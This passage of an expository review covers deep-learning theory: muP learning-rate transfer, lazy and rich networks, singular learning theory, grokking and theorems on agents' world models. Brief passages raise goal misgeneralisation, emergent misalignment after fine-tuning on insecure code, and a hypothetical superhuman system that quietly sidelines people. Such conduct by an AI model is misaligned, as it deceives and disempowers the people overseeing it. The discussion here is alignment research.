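The exact solution assumes uncorrelated inputs, a small learning rate and starting weights that keep the components from interfering with each other. Saxe and colleagues compared it with simulations of linear networks that started from small random weights, and with a nonlinear network. The networks had to associate 32 items with 1,000 features each, arranged like a family tree. The solution was a reasonable approximation in both cases, but they warned that the match with the nonlinear network probably depended on the task.

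Later research found that nonlinear networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) uses deep linear networks as building blocks for a theory of ReLU networks, a common nonlinear kind, but there is still no general solvable model of deep nonlinear learning.

*Thoughts on learning mechanics*, an essay by a researcher in the field, describes how the theory might apply to large models. The smooth loss curves of these models may consist of many small S-shaped jumps, with the model learning something specific in each. This would explain why developers can forecast the average loss much better than any single ability. But to forecast the abilities, they would need a list of the components of human language and their strengths, which nobody has.

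### Why a small network can set the learning rate for a large one

The theory's main practical success concerns the learning rate. A rate that is too high makes training unstable, and one that is too low wastes computing power. Under the usual set-up, the best rate falls as networks get wider, so a rate that suits a small model is too high for a large one. Testing many rates on the large model would cost too much.

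The best learning rate drifts because of how signals add up. Each unit in a hidden layer multiplies the signal from each of the n units in the previous layer by a weight, then sums the results. The weights start out random, so the signals largely cancel, but the changes made in training don't, because every weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss. Under Adam, a widely used learning rule, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient, so one step can change the sum by about n times the learning rate.

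Suppose the best learning rate for hidden layers with 256 units is 0.008, and every incoming signal has a size of 1. One training step can change a unit's summed input by up to 256 × 0.008, or about 2. At a width of 2,048, the same rate could change it by about 16. Dividing the rate by eight, to match the eightfold increase in width, gives 0.001 and brings the largest change back to about 2.

The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, applies this reasoning to every part of the network. Under Adam, the hidden layers' learning rate is inversely proportional to width. The embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, keeps the same rate at any width because it looks up each list instead of computing it as a sum over the network's width. Other rules shrink the starting weights. Developers can then tune a small model and calculate the settings for a large one, which is called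 hyperparameter transfer.

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) tested this on language models. According to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), the settings carried over from a model with 13 million parameters to a version of BERT with 350 million, and from one with 40 million to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. In the GPT-3 test, the search for settings took 7% as much compute as training the large model. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) has since proved the result for linear networks of any fixed depth as their width grows. In its experiments, the learning rate also carried over across widths for nonlinear networks trained with Adam, but the best learning rate seemed to fall as networks got deeper.

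Depth therefore needs its own rule. Each layer in a transformer adds its output to a running signal, so a deeper network adds more. A rule for depth corrects this by shrinking each layer's contribution as the number of layers rises. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested one such rule on networks with 8 to 24 layers, which also grew wider in proportion. The best learning rate fell from 0.016 to 0.008 without the rule, but stayed between 0.014 and 0.016 with it. The lowest losses were about the same either way, so the rule reduced the compute needed to find the best rate but didn't improve the models.

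Theorists still disagree about how much to shrink each layer's contribution. Dividing it by the depth leads to a different infinite network from dividing it by the square root of the depth. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, found that learning rates transferred under both rules, although earlier researchers had reported worse transfer with the square root.

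This team, based at Apple, also derived rules for the batch size (the amount of data the model processes before each update) and the length of training. The rate should be multiplied by

√(batch ratio / data ratio)

where each ratio compares the new run with the old one. If the network with 2,048 units trains on four times as much text with the same batch size, its rate falls from 0.001 to 0.0005. If the batch is also four times as large, the rate returns to 0.001. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, follows a similar rule, as do some of Adam's other settings.

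The square-root rule for training length has weaker support than the rule for width. Mlodozeniec and colleagues observed it in experiments and then offered an explanation, and they note that an earlier study had fitted exponents between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on model size. *Summer-22B* (2026), a report on building a video model, found square-root relationships for both batch size and training length, though the model's developers warn that these may not hold elsewhere. In the same project, learning rates tuned on a 30-million-parameter model needed little adjustment at 1 billion parameters.

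The rules also depend on the optimizer. For one version of Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) derives a hidden-layer learning rate that falls with the square root of width. Making a network eight times wider then divides the rate by about 2.8, instead of by 8 as with Adam. A theorist can derive the new exponent when the optimizer changes, but couldn't predict it from a line fitted to runs with Adam.

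### When the rule works but its derivation doesn't

Some of μP's assumptions seem to fail in practice. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* that these assumptions hold only briefly at the start of language-model training, after which weight decay keeps the changes in a network's internal signals similar across widths. They conclude that μP mostly acts as a warm-up, a period of gentler training at the beginning, and that developers could largely replace it with a different warm-up schedule.

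*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) also reports that transfer works well although the assumptions don't hold. It emphasises the embedding layer, which gets a much higher learning rate under μP than under the standard set-up. Setting that rate too low held back the rest of the network and made training unstable. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites recent research finding that μP helps mainly early in training, and that developers must adjust weight decay to extend the benefit.

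The rule can still be useful, but this weakens the reason for trusting it far beyond the tested range. If transfer depends on weight decay, a developer who changes the weight decay may lose transfer even while following the original theory. Simon and colleagues accept that the theory doesn't fully explain its own success. It describes what happens as width goes to infinity, but the widths of real networks are far smaller than the sizes of their datasets, so its practical value depends on how quickly the best settings stop changing as width grows.

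Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned separate settings for 13 types of component in a model with 50 million parameters. A model with one shared group of settings needed 2.3 times as much training to do equally well. They then transferred both sets of settings to a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 16 times as much text. The separate settings still helped, but their advantage shrank to a factor of about 1.3. The researchers don't know whether the transfer was imperfect or whether very large models gain less from separate settings. Their evidence comes from only one kind of network, one dataset and one schedule for lowering the learning rate.

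### Lazy and rich networks

The mathematics behind μP came from a puzzle about very wide networks. When theorists first studied training at infinite width, they found that networks could fit their data while hardly changing their features, which are the properties of the input that a network represents internally, such as an edge in a picture. Theorists now call networks that train this way lazy, and those that learn new features rich.

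Whether a wide network must change its features noticeably to learn depends on how strongly it scales down its output. Suppose the output is the sum of signals from n hidden units, divided by √n. To raise the output by 1, each signal need only rise by 1/√n, which is 0.001 with a million units. The network can therefore learn while its features barely change. If it divides by n instead, each signal must rise by 1, however many units there are, so the features must change noticeably.

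In a small experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When the larger network's output was scaled down, its weights grew and clustered around the three directions that the smaller network used. When its output was scaled up, its weights hardly moved. The loss fell in both cases, so the loss alone wouldn't have shown that the network had found the structure of the task only in the first.

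Lazy networks are much easier to analyse. Their output depends linearly on their parameters, so a training step on one example x changes the output for another example x′ in proportion to

K(x, x′) = gradient at x · gradient at x′

Here the gradients are of the network's output, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. K stays fixed during training, so theorists can accurately predict how well lazy networks will do on new data. But lazy theory, like Hooke's law, is misleading outside its regime. It often underestimates how well ordinary networks will do, because they learn useful features and so need fewer examples.

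Theories of rich networks tend to require a new set of equations for each architecture, which only a computer can solve. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, doubt that any theory could account exactly for every choice of architecture, data and training method. They try to predict only how quantities scale, which is often easier. For example, doubling P doubles the area under the curve g(x/P), because the curve becomes twice as wide. This is true for almost any g, so we can predict the doubling without knowing the curve's shape.

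They ask how many examples a network needs before it can learn a task. They imagine drawing networks at random and then favouring those that fit the data. A random network has only a tiny probability p of already matching the target function closely. Each training example can raise that probability by a limited factor, so the number of examples must be at least

P ≈ −(2κ/k) × ln p

where k is the average squared error of random networks on the training data and κ sets how much error the training tolerates. If both are 1 and p is one in 10^100, the network needs at least 460 examples. If p is one in 10^200, it needs at least 920.

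Very few random networks match the target, and Rubin and colleagues use this to predict what trained networks look like inside. They consider three possibilities. A layer may pass on the features it receives unchanged, as in a lazy network, the whole layer may amplify one feature slightly, or single units may specialise in that feature. The researchers estimate the probability of each combination across the network and expect the most probable one to appear. They checked their predictions on networks with two or three layers, on convolutional networks (often used for images) and on attention heads, which are components of transformers.

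This method predicts a change in a network's internal organisation, not just in its score, as its width or training data grows. It is presented as a heuristic and assumes that a randomly drawn network that fits the data is a good model of a trained one. It has been tested only at scales far below that of a commercial language model.

### Has the theory earned its confidence?

Simon and colleagues answer several objections. To those who say that decades of work have produced no theory, they reply that the most interesting networks are recent and that far more people now study them. Others object that large language models are too complicated. Simon and colleagues agree that a full account is a long way off, but think that theories of separate parts can be useful sooner, as with hyperparameter transfer. To those who expect AI systems to understand themselves before humans understand them, they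 reply that human scientists will probably take part in that work for some time, and that people need a theory they can follow to oversee AI.

*Quick Paper Review*, a response on the forum LessWrong, argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained facts that people already knew. Its writer makes an exception for rules such as μP, but thinks researchers could have found them by experiment or with a simple toy model. Deep-learning engineers have told him that academic theories of this kind haven't helped them with language models.

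The first criticism is more serious, because an explanation devised after the event gives little indication of where a theory will stop working. Deep linear networks are less open to it, since their equations give the time of each jump in advance. It seems less damaging that μP follows from a toy model. The derivations that survive a change of scale are often simple, and the work at Apple and on *Summer-22B* shows that some engineers use the results.

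A commenter on the review argued that the failure of a sophisticated theory of learning to explain leading language models suggests that the important structure is in the data. The reviewer replied that the learning process must matter too, because a rock can't generalise however much data it is given. Simon and colleagues want theories of both the data and the learning process. But *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, which is sympathetic to the programme, says that no theory of data so far is satisfying.

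Poggio and Gabrieli (2026), in *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, propose two principles that might fill the gap. The first is that the functions worth learning are built from small, reusable parts, each depending on only a few inputs. They argue that any function a computer can calculate efficiently must be built this way. The second, which they call more conjectural, is that real tasks give even a poorly trained network simple signals to follow. If the first principle is right, it should apply to more capable systems too. It would explain why deep networks can learn at all, but not why a particular network learns one function rather than another that also fits the data.

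### What would it tell us about conduct?

Learning mechanics wasn't designed to predict an AI system's conduct. Simon and colleagues compare it to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They say that learning mechanics is the furthest from psychology. *Quick Paper Review* adds that the programme doesn't aim to recover the algorithm that a particular network has learned, so it can't be used to audit one.

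Predicting a network's behaviour would take much more than a law of training. Physics constrains what animals can do, but nobody predicts a dog's behaviour from the physics of its neurons. Similarly, two networks could follow the same law of training and have the same loss curve but pursue different goals.

Even so, a solvable model can sometimes predict which of two goals a system will learn. Suppose that in a linear version of the CoinRun game, the coin and the end of the level always appear together in training. The coin produces an input of size 1 and the end of the level an input of size 3. Training from near-zero weights changes each weight in proportion to its input, so the final weights are in the ratio 1 to 3. Each cue contributes its weight times its input, so the contributions are in the ratio 1 to 9. If the coin later appears away from the end, the coin alone produces only 10%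 of the original response. The model therefore predicts that the system will respond mainly to the more prominent cue, even though both cues fit the training data perfectly.

To make the same prediction for a real agent, researchers would need to know which features it represents and how strongly. Learning mechanics might help them find out. Many methods for studying the inside of a network assume, for instance, that each feature corresponds to a direction in its internal signals, or that only a few features matter for any one input. Simon and colleagues hope to derive such assumptions from the training process and show where those assumptions fail. They list this as an open problem, along with solvable models of reinforcement learning.

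Lazy networks may offer a more direct link to behaviour. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models behave almost linearly during fine-tuning, even though their original training was not lazy. If so, K could help a developer estimate, before fine-tuning a model on insecure code, how the first steps would change its answers to unrelated questions. Emergent misalignment would be a good test, since Evans knew of no theory that had predicted it. But the calculation requires gradients from the model itself, so a developer could use it to foresee problems before fine-tuning a powerful model, but not when deciding whether to build it.

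## Can the training data explain how a network behaves in new situations?

Developers influence what a network learns mainly by choosing its training data. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that AI alignment therefore requires understanding how patterns in the data become structure inside a network, and how that structure determines what the network does with new inputs. Two networks can score equally well on the training data but compute their answers in different ways. They can then behave differently on new kinds of input, and more tests on familiar kinds wouldn't reveal the difference.

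### Same examples, different rules

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) created this situation on purpose in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets as valid or invalid. The valid strings were all properly nested, as in (()()), and the invalid ones all had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore get every answer right either by checking the nesting or by counting each kind of bracket. The two rules disagree only about strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers of each bracket but aren't properly nested, and the researchers left all of these out of the training data.

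Every network scored at least 99% on new strings of the familiar kind. On 1,000 of the strings that the researchers had left out, most networks either accepted nearly all of them or rejected most of them. A small third group judged these strings by their first bracket, although these networks hadn't relied on that rule for familiar strings. Networks with the same design could learn different rules from different random starts.

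The researchers could often predict the rule by looking inside a network while it processed familiar strings. If some of its attention heads tracked the nesting, it usually rejected the badly nested strings later. But some of these heads worked against the nesting rule, so they helped predict what the network would do without causing it.

### What the learning coefficient measures

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is an account of which solution a learner will settle on. It starts from the fact that many parameter settings make a network compute the same function. In a deep linear network with two layers, the strength of a component is the product of two connection weights. If fitting the data requires a strength of 4, the network can use 2 × 2, 1 × 4, 8 × 0.5 or any other pair whose product is 4. In ordinary networks, if a unit's output is unused,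 its incoming weights can take any values without changing the function. Classical statistics mostly assumes that different parameter settings give different functions. Models that violate this assumption are called singular.

The learning coefficient, λ, measures how tightly the data pin down a solution. Take all the settings near the solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's own loss. As ε shrinks, the volume V that these settings fill shrinks roughly as

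V ∝ ε^λ

so halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ.

Suppose two parameters each have a single right value, and the loss rises with the square of the distance from that pair of values. The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc with a radius proportional to √ε. Its area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. In the example with a and b, the settings form a thin strip along the curve ab = 4. The strip's width is proportional to √ε but its length hardly changes, so its area is roughly proportional to √ε and λ is ½.

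Each direction that the data pin down in this way adds ½ to λ, and each free direction adds nothing. A direction in which the loss rises more gently, as the fourth power of the distance, adds ¼. If the data pinned down all d parameters of a model, λ would be d/2, but in neural networks it is lower. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that it uses few effective parameters.

### When the less accurate solution wins

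Most of the theory's results are about a Bayesian learner, which gives each parameter setting a probability according to how well it explains the data, rather than choosing a single setting. A solution's total probability comes from all the settings around it, so one solution can be more probable than another either because it fits the data better or because more settings produce it.

After n training examples, the weight of a setting with loss L is proportional to e^(−nL). Settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the best are hard to tell apart with n examples, and they fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ. The solution's total weight is therefore about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this weight is the free energy,

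F ≈ nL + λ log n

and the learner favours the solution with the lowest free energy.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.100 and a λ of 5, while a more accurate but more complex one has a loss of 0.099 and a λ of 20.

| Training examples | F of the simple solution | F of the accurate solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,046 | 1,174 |
| 180,000 | 18,060 | 18,062 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,069 | 99,276 |

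The learner favours the simple solution until it has seen about 180,000 examples, and the accurate one after that. It switches when n / log n reaches the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss, which is 15 / 0.001 = 15,000.

So more data can refine the learner's current solution or replace it with another. The replacement may come without warning. At 100,000 examples the two free energies differ by about 73, so the odds against the accurate solution are about e^73 to 1, and anyone studying the learner then would see only the simple solution.

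The difference in loss might come from rare exceptions that only the complex solution handles correctly. If these exceptions were ten times rarer, the difference would shrink to 0.0001 and the switch would come at about 2.2 million examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about this because good conduct may involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, while a cruder rule gets most training cases right. Even if the aligned solution fits the data best, a learner with limited data may settle on the cruder one.

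If the data never distinguish the solutions, as with the bracket strings or a coin that is always at the end of the level, their losses are equal and only λ determines which is favoured. Adding more data of the same kind then increases the simple solution's advantage.

### Following λ through training

Exact values of λ are hard to derive even for small networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper limits for some solutions that earlier formulas didn't cover. For larger networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling parameter settings near the trained ones and recording how much the loss rises. The usual method takes steps like those of training but adds random noise, while a pull towards the trained values keeps the samples nearby. The estimate is

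λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained network)

where β determines how strongly the sampling favours low loss. If nβ is 1,000 and the average loss rises by 0.012, the estimate is 12. Because it describes one particular solution, it is called the local learning coefficient.

Researchers can repeat the estimate on copies of a network saved throughout its training. Developmental interpretability is the study of networks through how their structure forms. In small transformers, changes in λ have marked stages of learning, and estimates for individual attention heads have shown the heads taking on different roles. Small language models tend to learn first which words follow each other, then longer phrases, and later patterns such as nested brackets.

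*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) used λ to study a switch between two solutions. The researchers trained a transformer with 2.65 million parameters on short series of worked examples. In each series, one hidden rule connected the questions to the answers, and the network had to predict the next answer. The rules came from a fixed list, whose length the researchers varied from one rule to 32,768. A network could work out each rule from the examples, a method that also handles rules outside the list. Or it could memorise the list and pick the rule that fitted best, which is more accurate in training but worse for new rules.

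With 16 to 128 rules, the networks first moved towards the general method, and their errors on new rules fell. They then moved towards the memorised list, and those errors rose again. A network tested partway through training would have coped well with new rules, but more training on the same task took away much of that ability. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports shifts between general and memorised solutions in two other kinds of task.

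The estimates of λ partly matched the theory. The memorised solution's λ rose with the length of the list and overtook the general solution's at about the length where the networks began to take this detour. But it unexpectedly stopped rising once the list had more than 32 rules. The theory implies that networks should always end up with the more accurate memorised solution, yet those with 362 or more rules kept the general solution until training ended. Carroll and colleagues couldn't say whether this was due to too little training, the networks' limited capacity or a real difference between Bayesian learning and ordinary training.

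### Grokking

In grokking, a network changes in the opposite direction, from memorising to generalising. The standard example is modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. At first the network memorises the sums in its training data and gets others wrong. Long afterwards, it suddenly begins to get the others right too. Researchers looked inside such networks and found that they had developed a method of addition.

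Singular learning theory explains why the network ends up with a general method more easily than it explains the delay. Memorising the sums and using a general method fit the training data about equally well, but the general method is simpler, so it should have the lower λ and be favoured. By the same reasoning, though, it should be favoured from the start. As Carroll and colleagues point out, the trade-off between loss and λ can't account for a switch to a simpler solution. Explaining that switch requires the smaller terms that the free-energy formula leaves out.

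Suppose the general solution has a λ of 5 and the memorised one a λ of 20, but the general solution is much rarer among all possible settings, which adds 150 to its free energy. The memorised solution then has the lower free energy until 15 log n exceeds 150, at about 22,000 examples. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) also treats grokking as a competition between regions of low loss. In a typical grokking experiment, however, the network sees the same examples repeatedly, so n has to stand for training time instead of the amount of data, and no theorem justifies that substitution.

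### Choosing the data to get the rule

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used the theory in reverse, to find training data that would lead networks to a chosen rule. They returned to the bracket task, where counting brackets and checking their nesting have equal loss, so λ should determine which one a network learns. They estimated how giving more weight to each training string would change each solution's λ.

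One type of string was correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. These strings raised the λ of the nesting solution. Another type had two extra brackets of one kind but followed a different pattern, and the researchers expected it to raise the λ of the counting solution. They added more strings of one type or the other to the training data and trained 100 networks on each version. Both rules still gave the same answer for every training string.

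With the original data, the networks rejected an average of 31% of the test strings that had equal numbers but bad nesting. With extra nearly nested strings, the average fell to 0.4%, and all 100 networks learned to count. This goes against common sense, because almost correct examples look like a good way to teach nesting. With extra strings of the other type, the average rose to 49.7%.

The strings that were predicted to raise the λ of the counting solution instead lowered λ in all the networks measured, most of all in those that checked the nesting. The rule shifted in the direction the researchers wanted, but not for the reason they expected. They suggest that their calculation, which assumes tiny changes to the data, may have been inaccurate for changes this large.

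They also varied the training of a language model with 3 million parameters. When they gave no weight to certain repeated phrases in its training text, the attention heads that continue such phrases almost entirely failed to form. When they gave those phrases four times the usual weight, the heads formed sooner. This is weaker evidence for the theory, since anyone might guess without it that a model must train on repeated phrases to learn to continue them.

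### Evidence from larger language models

Much of the work on larger models uses Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested models with up to 6.9 billion parameters by rounding their weights more and more coarsely. A solution with a low λ should tolerate coarse rounding, because many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well. The researchers measured how fine the rounding had to be to keep the rise in loss within 0.5. Over a large part of training, the required fineness had a nearly linear relationship with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The result supports the estimates, but λ also rose during training, so anything else that changed steadily over that period might have fitted well too.

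A harder test is whether λ can identify the parts of a network that do a particular job. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, using 154 copies from its training. They switched off each of its 144 components in turn to measure how much the model relied on it to close brackets. In the final copy, ranking the components by this effect and by estimated λ gave a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The correlation fell to 0.16 when the brackets were in natural text instead of artificial strings.

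They also found that the usual sampling method moved each weight in this model by several times its typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained solution. When the researchers kept the changes small enough to preserve the predictions, the loss rose almost exactly as the square of the distance from the trained weights. Ordinary curvature, a much older measure, then accounted for nearly all of the estimate. The estimate also kept rising as the measurement became more sensitive, because there was no clear gap between free and constrained directions.

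The amount of computation required is another obstacle. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that the usual estimators need many passes through the data, and proposes a way to measure volume with less computation, using a small number of samples. Urdshals and colleagues add that estimates of λ depend on the sampling settings, and that nobody knows the true value for a large transformer.

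In models with at least a billion parameters, estimates of λ have tracked how far a model can be compressed and, in one artificial task, roughly which components matter. Wang and Murfet used λ to predict which of two rules a small network would follow on new inputs, but neither of these studies did this for a large model.

### Does the theory describe ordinary training?

Developers train networks by gradient descent, not by Bayesian inference. Gradient descent follows one path through the possible settings and may never reach the solution with the lowest free energy. Wang and Murfet call the link between gradient descent and Bayesian inference a hypothesis, not a theorem. They consider their results evidence for it because they used Bayesian reasoning to choose the data, then trained the networks in the ordinary way. Carroll and colleagues' results are mixed, because their networks took the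 predicted detour but sometimes failed to complete it.

The free-energy formula is also exact only in the limit of infinite data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, an essay published online, accepts the theorem but argues that with realistic amounts of data, the errors could be enormous in networks with many parameters. It also points out that the result requires exact redundancy. In a real network, two parameter settings that seem equivalent may differ very slightly, and a learner with enough data could tell them apart. Mathematicians can state precisely the conditions under which the theory holds, but nobody knows how close today's models are to meeting them.

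The standard results assume that examples come independently from a fixed source, but in reinforcement learning, an agent's actions affect what it sees next. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues list this as another challenge, and it has become more pressing as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

### Is the simple solution the intended one?

Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, doubts that the theory is very significant, especially as an explanation of generalisation. There is good reason to doubt that it explains generalisation, because a low λ means only that many parameter settings produce a solution, which may still be wrong outside the training data. Most of the networks that Wang and Murfet trained on the original bracket strings learned to count, which would be a failure if the goal were to check the nesting.

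In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré replied that singular learning theory does not currently provide everything people want from a theory of deep learning, and that Skalse should have made this clear at the start. He added that nothing prevents researchers from investigating how λ relates to the explanation Skalse prefers. Another commenter on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* conceded that some mathematical points remained open, but felt that the theory had removed enough of the mystery anyway.

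Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that simple solutions may be unsafe, because training data contain simple and widespread patterns that nobody wants an AI system to act on. A superhuman system might learn, for instance, that humans make comparatively poor decisions, and sideline people without openly contradicting them. The researchers also point out that developers compress models to run them on phones and robots, which tends to sacrifice accuracy for simplicity. If good behaviour depends on the more complex solution, compression could damage that behaviour.

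Which solution is simplest also depends on the network. Li and colleagues found that one-layer networks never learned to check the nesting, and that two-layer networks leaned towards it more than three-layer ones. Weight decay pushed two-layer networks towards checking the nesting, but one-layer and three-layer networks towards counting. So even if the free-energy formula holds for every network, researchers can't assume that the simplest solution in a small model will still be the simplest in a larger one. They would have to estimate λ again in the larger model, which they can do only once it is trained.

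## What must be true of any capable agent, however it is built?

Researchers have to estimate λ for every new network. Some theorists avoid this by leaving the network out of the theory. They assume only that an agent is competent, meaning that it does nearly as well as possible on a stated range of tasks, and try to prove what else must be true of it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls such results selection theorems. These theorems apply equally to a transformer, a hand-written program and a rat, so a new architecture or training method can't make them obsolete. They should apply better to more capable systems, because those systems come closer to satisfying the premise.

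No future system can refute a valid theorem, but the theorem's premises may never be true of real systems, or its conclusion may be too general to be useful.

### An ideal that nobody can compute

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence itself without mentioning brains, computers or training. They took it to be the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and expressed this as

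Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action given everything it has observed. An environment μ is any computable process that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, and the sum covers all such environments. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. The total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's intelligence.

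Hutter had already described AIXI, an ideal agent that would get the highest possible score but that nobody can build. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly either, because no program can work out K for every environment. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure K. Changing the language may raise or lower an environment's K by 20 bits, which changes its weight by a factor of about a million.

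We could predict little about a real system even from its exact score, because very different agents can have the same one. Take two environments with programs of 3 and 6 bits, whose weights are 1/8 and 1/64. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simpler environment and nothing in the other adds 0.1 to its total, as does an agent that earns 0.7 in the simpler one and 0.8 in the other. We can't tell from the score which of them will fail completely in the harder environment. A theory of AIXI also lacks what Garrabrant calls robustness to scaling down, since an agent with limited computing power doesn't necessarily behave like a slightly worse AIXI.

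### Why a robust agent must know causes

More useful theorems assume a kind of competence that a real agent might have. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. She can't experiment on the patients, so she has to work out from what she already knows how the treatment changes their risks. The paper proves that an agent that can cope with enough changes of this sort must have learned a causal model of its environment.

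A causal model records which things directly affect which others, and how strongly. It predicts the effects of interventions, which correlations alone can't do. For example, illness and fever are correlated, but a causal model also predicts that curing the illness will bring down the fever and that cooling the patient won't cure the illness.

In the theorem, the agent makes one decision and gets a score that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. The decision doesn't change the parts of the environment that affect the score, just as a diagnosis doesn't change which disease a patient has. No single decision is best in every possible environment. The agent must cope with a large set of distribution shifts, and it knows which one has occurred. These shifts include every change to a variable that is made regardless of the other variables' values, such as fixing it at a particular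 value, and every random mixture of such changes.

If the agent always makes the best decision, an observer who knows the scoring rule can reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects the score, just by watching what the agent decides after each shift. This holds for almost all tasks of this type, and the exceptions depend on exact numerical coincidences.

A simplified version of the doctor's problem shows how the reconstruction works. She scores 1 point for treating an ill patient, loses 1 for treating a healthy one and scores 0 for doing nothing. She should therefore treat anyone whose chance of illness is above 50%. She knows that people vaccinated by the hospital have a 20% chance of illness. The observer doesn't know this but wants to find out. He tells her that the next patient comes from the vaccinated group with probability q, and otherwise from a group in which everyone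 is ill. The patient's chance of illness is

0.2q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.8q

which equals 50% when q is 0.625. The doctor treats the patient if q is lower than this and does nothing if it is higher. An observer who varies q and sees her change her decision at 0.625 can calculate 1 − 0.5/0.625 = 0.2. If he does the same with unvaccinated people and she changes her decision at 0.833, he learns that their chance of illness is 40%. He has measured the effect of the vaccine without examining a patient. The doctor must have had this information, because otherwise she would have switched at the wrong points and lost marks.

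Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also consider agents with some regret, which is the shortfall from the best possible average score. If the doctor's regret is at most 0.05 points, she might switch anywhere between q = 0.59 and q = 0.66, and the observer's estimate could be anywhere from 16% to 24%. He could still distinguish 20% from 40%, but not from 22%. The error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and the observer may miss weak causal links.

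This result sets a limit on systems of any size. Data that show only how often two things occur together usually aren't enough to determine which causes the other. Without further information or assumptions, no training method can produce an agent from such data that copes with every shift in the set.

But the premise is very demanding, because the agent has to cope with changes to every relevant variable, including ones it never observes. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have less complete causal knowledge, but their theorem doesn't establish how much it would have.

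### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that stays in one environment but has to reach many different goals. The agent's actions now change the environment. A world model here gives the probability P that a particular action in one state will lead to a particular next state.

The environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and can reach from any other. Its probabilities don't change over time. A goal is a series of steps, or a choice between several such series, and its depth n is the number of steps. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. An agent with a failure rate of δ reaches every goal up to depth n with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Richens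 and colleagues prove that an observer can then use its choices to calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.3, n is 1,000 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.022 of P. For an agent that reaches its goals only a tenth as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.9), the estimate would still be within 0.065.

The proof works by making the agent bet. Suppose a robot will push a sticky door ten times, and the door opens on 30% of pushes. Before it starts, the robot must bet either that the door will open at most r times or that it will open more than r times. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. The best robot therefore bets on "more than r" when r is 2 and on "at most r" when r is 3. From this switch, an observer can infer that the door opens on between 25.9% and 35.5% of pushes. With 100 pushes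 and a switch at r = 30, the range narrows to between 29.6% and 30.6%.

We can learn less from a less reliable robot. If it needs to achieve only half the best possible chance of success, it could switch when r is 2, 3 or 4.

An agent that plans only one step ahead is an exception. To open the door in one step, it needs to know only that pushing works more often than pulling, not how often pushing works. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any information about the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always chooses the best action.

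A further experiment tested the method on agents that broke the theorem's premise. The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and the agents learned from records of random behaviour. At every depth there were some goals they never reached. But the average error in the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as it would have under the theorem.

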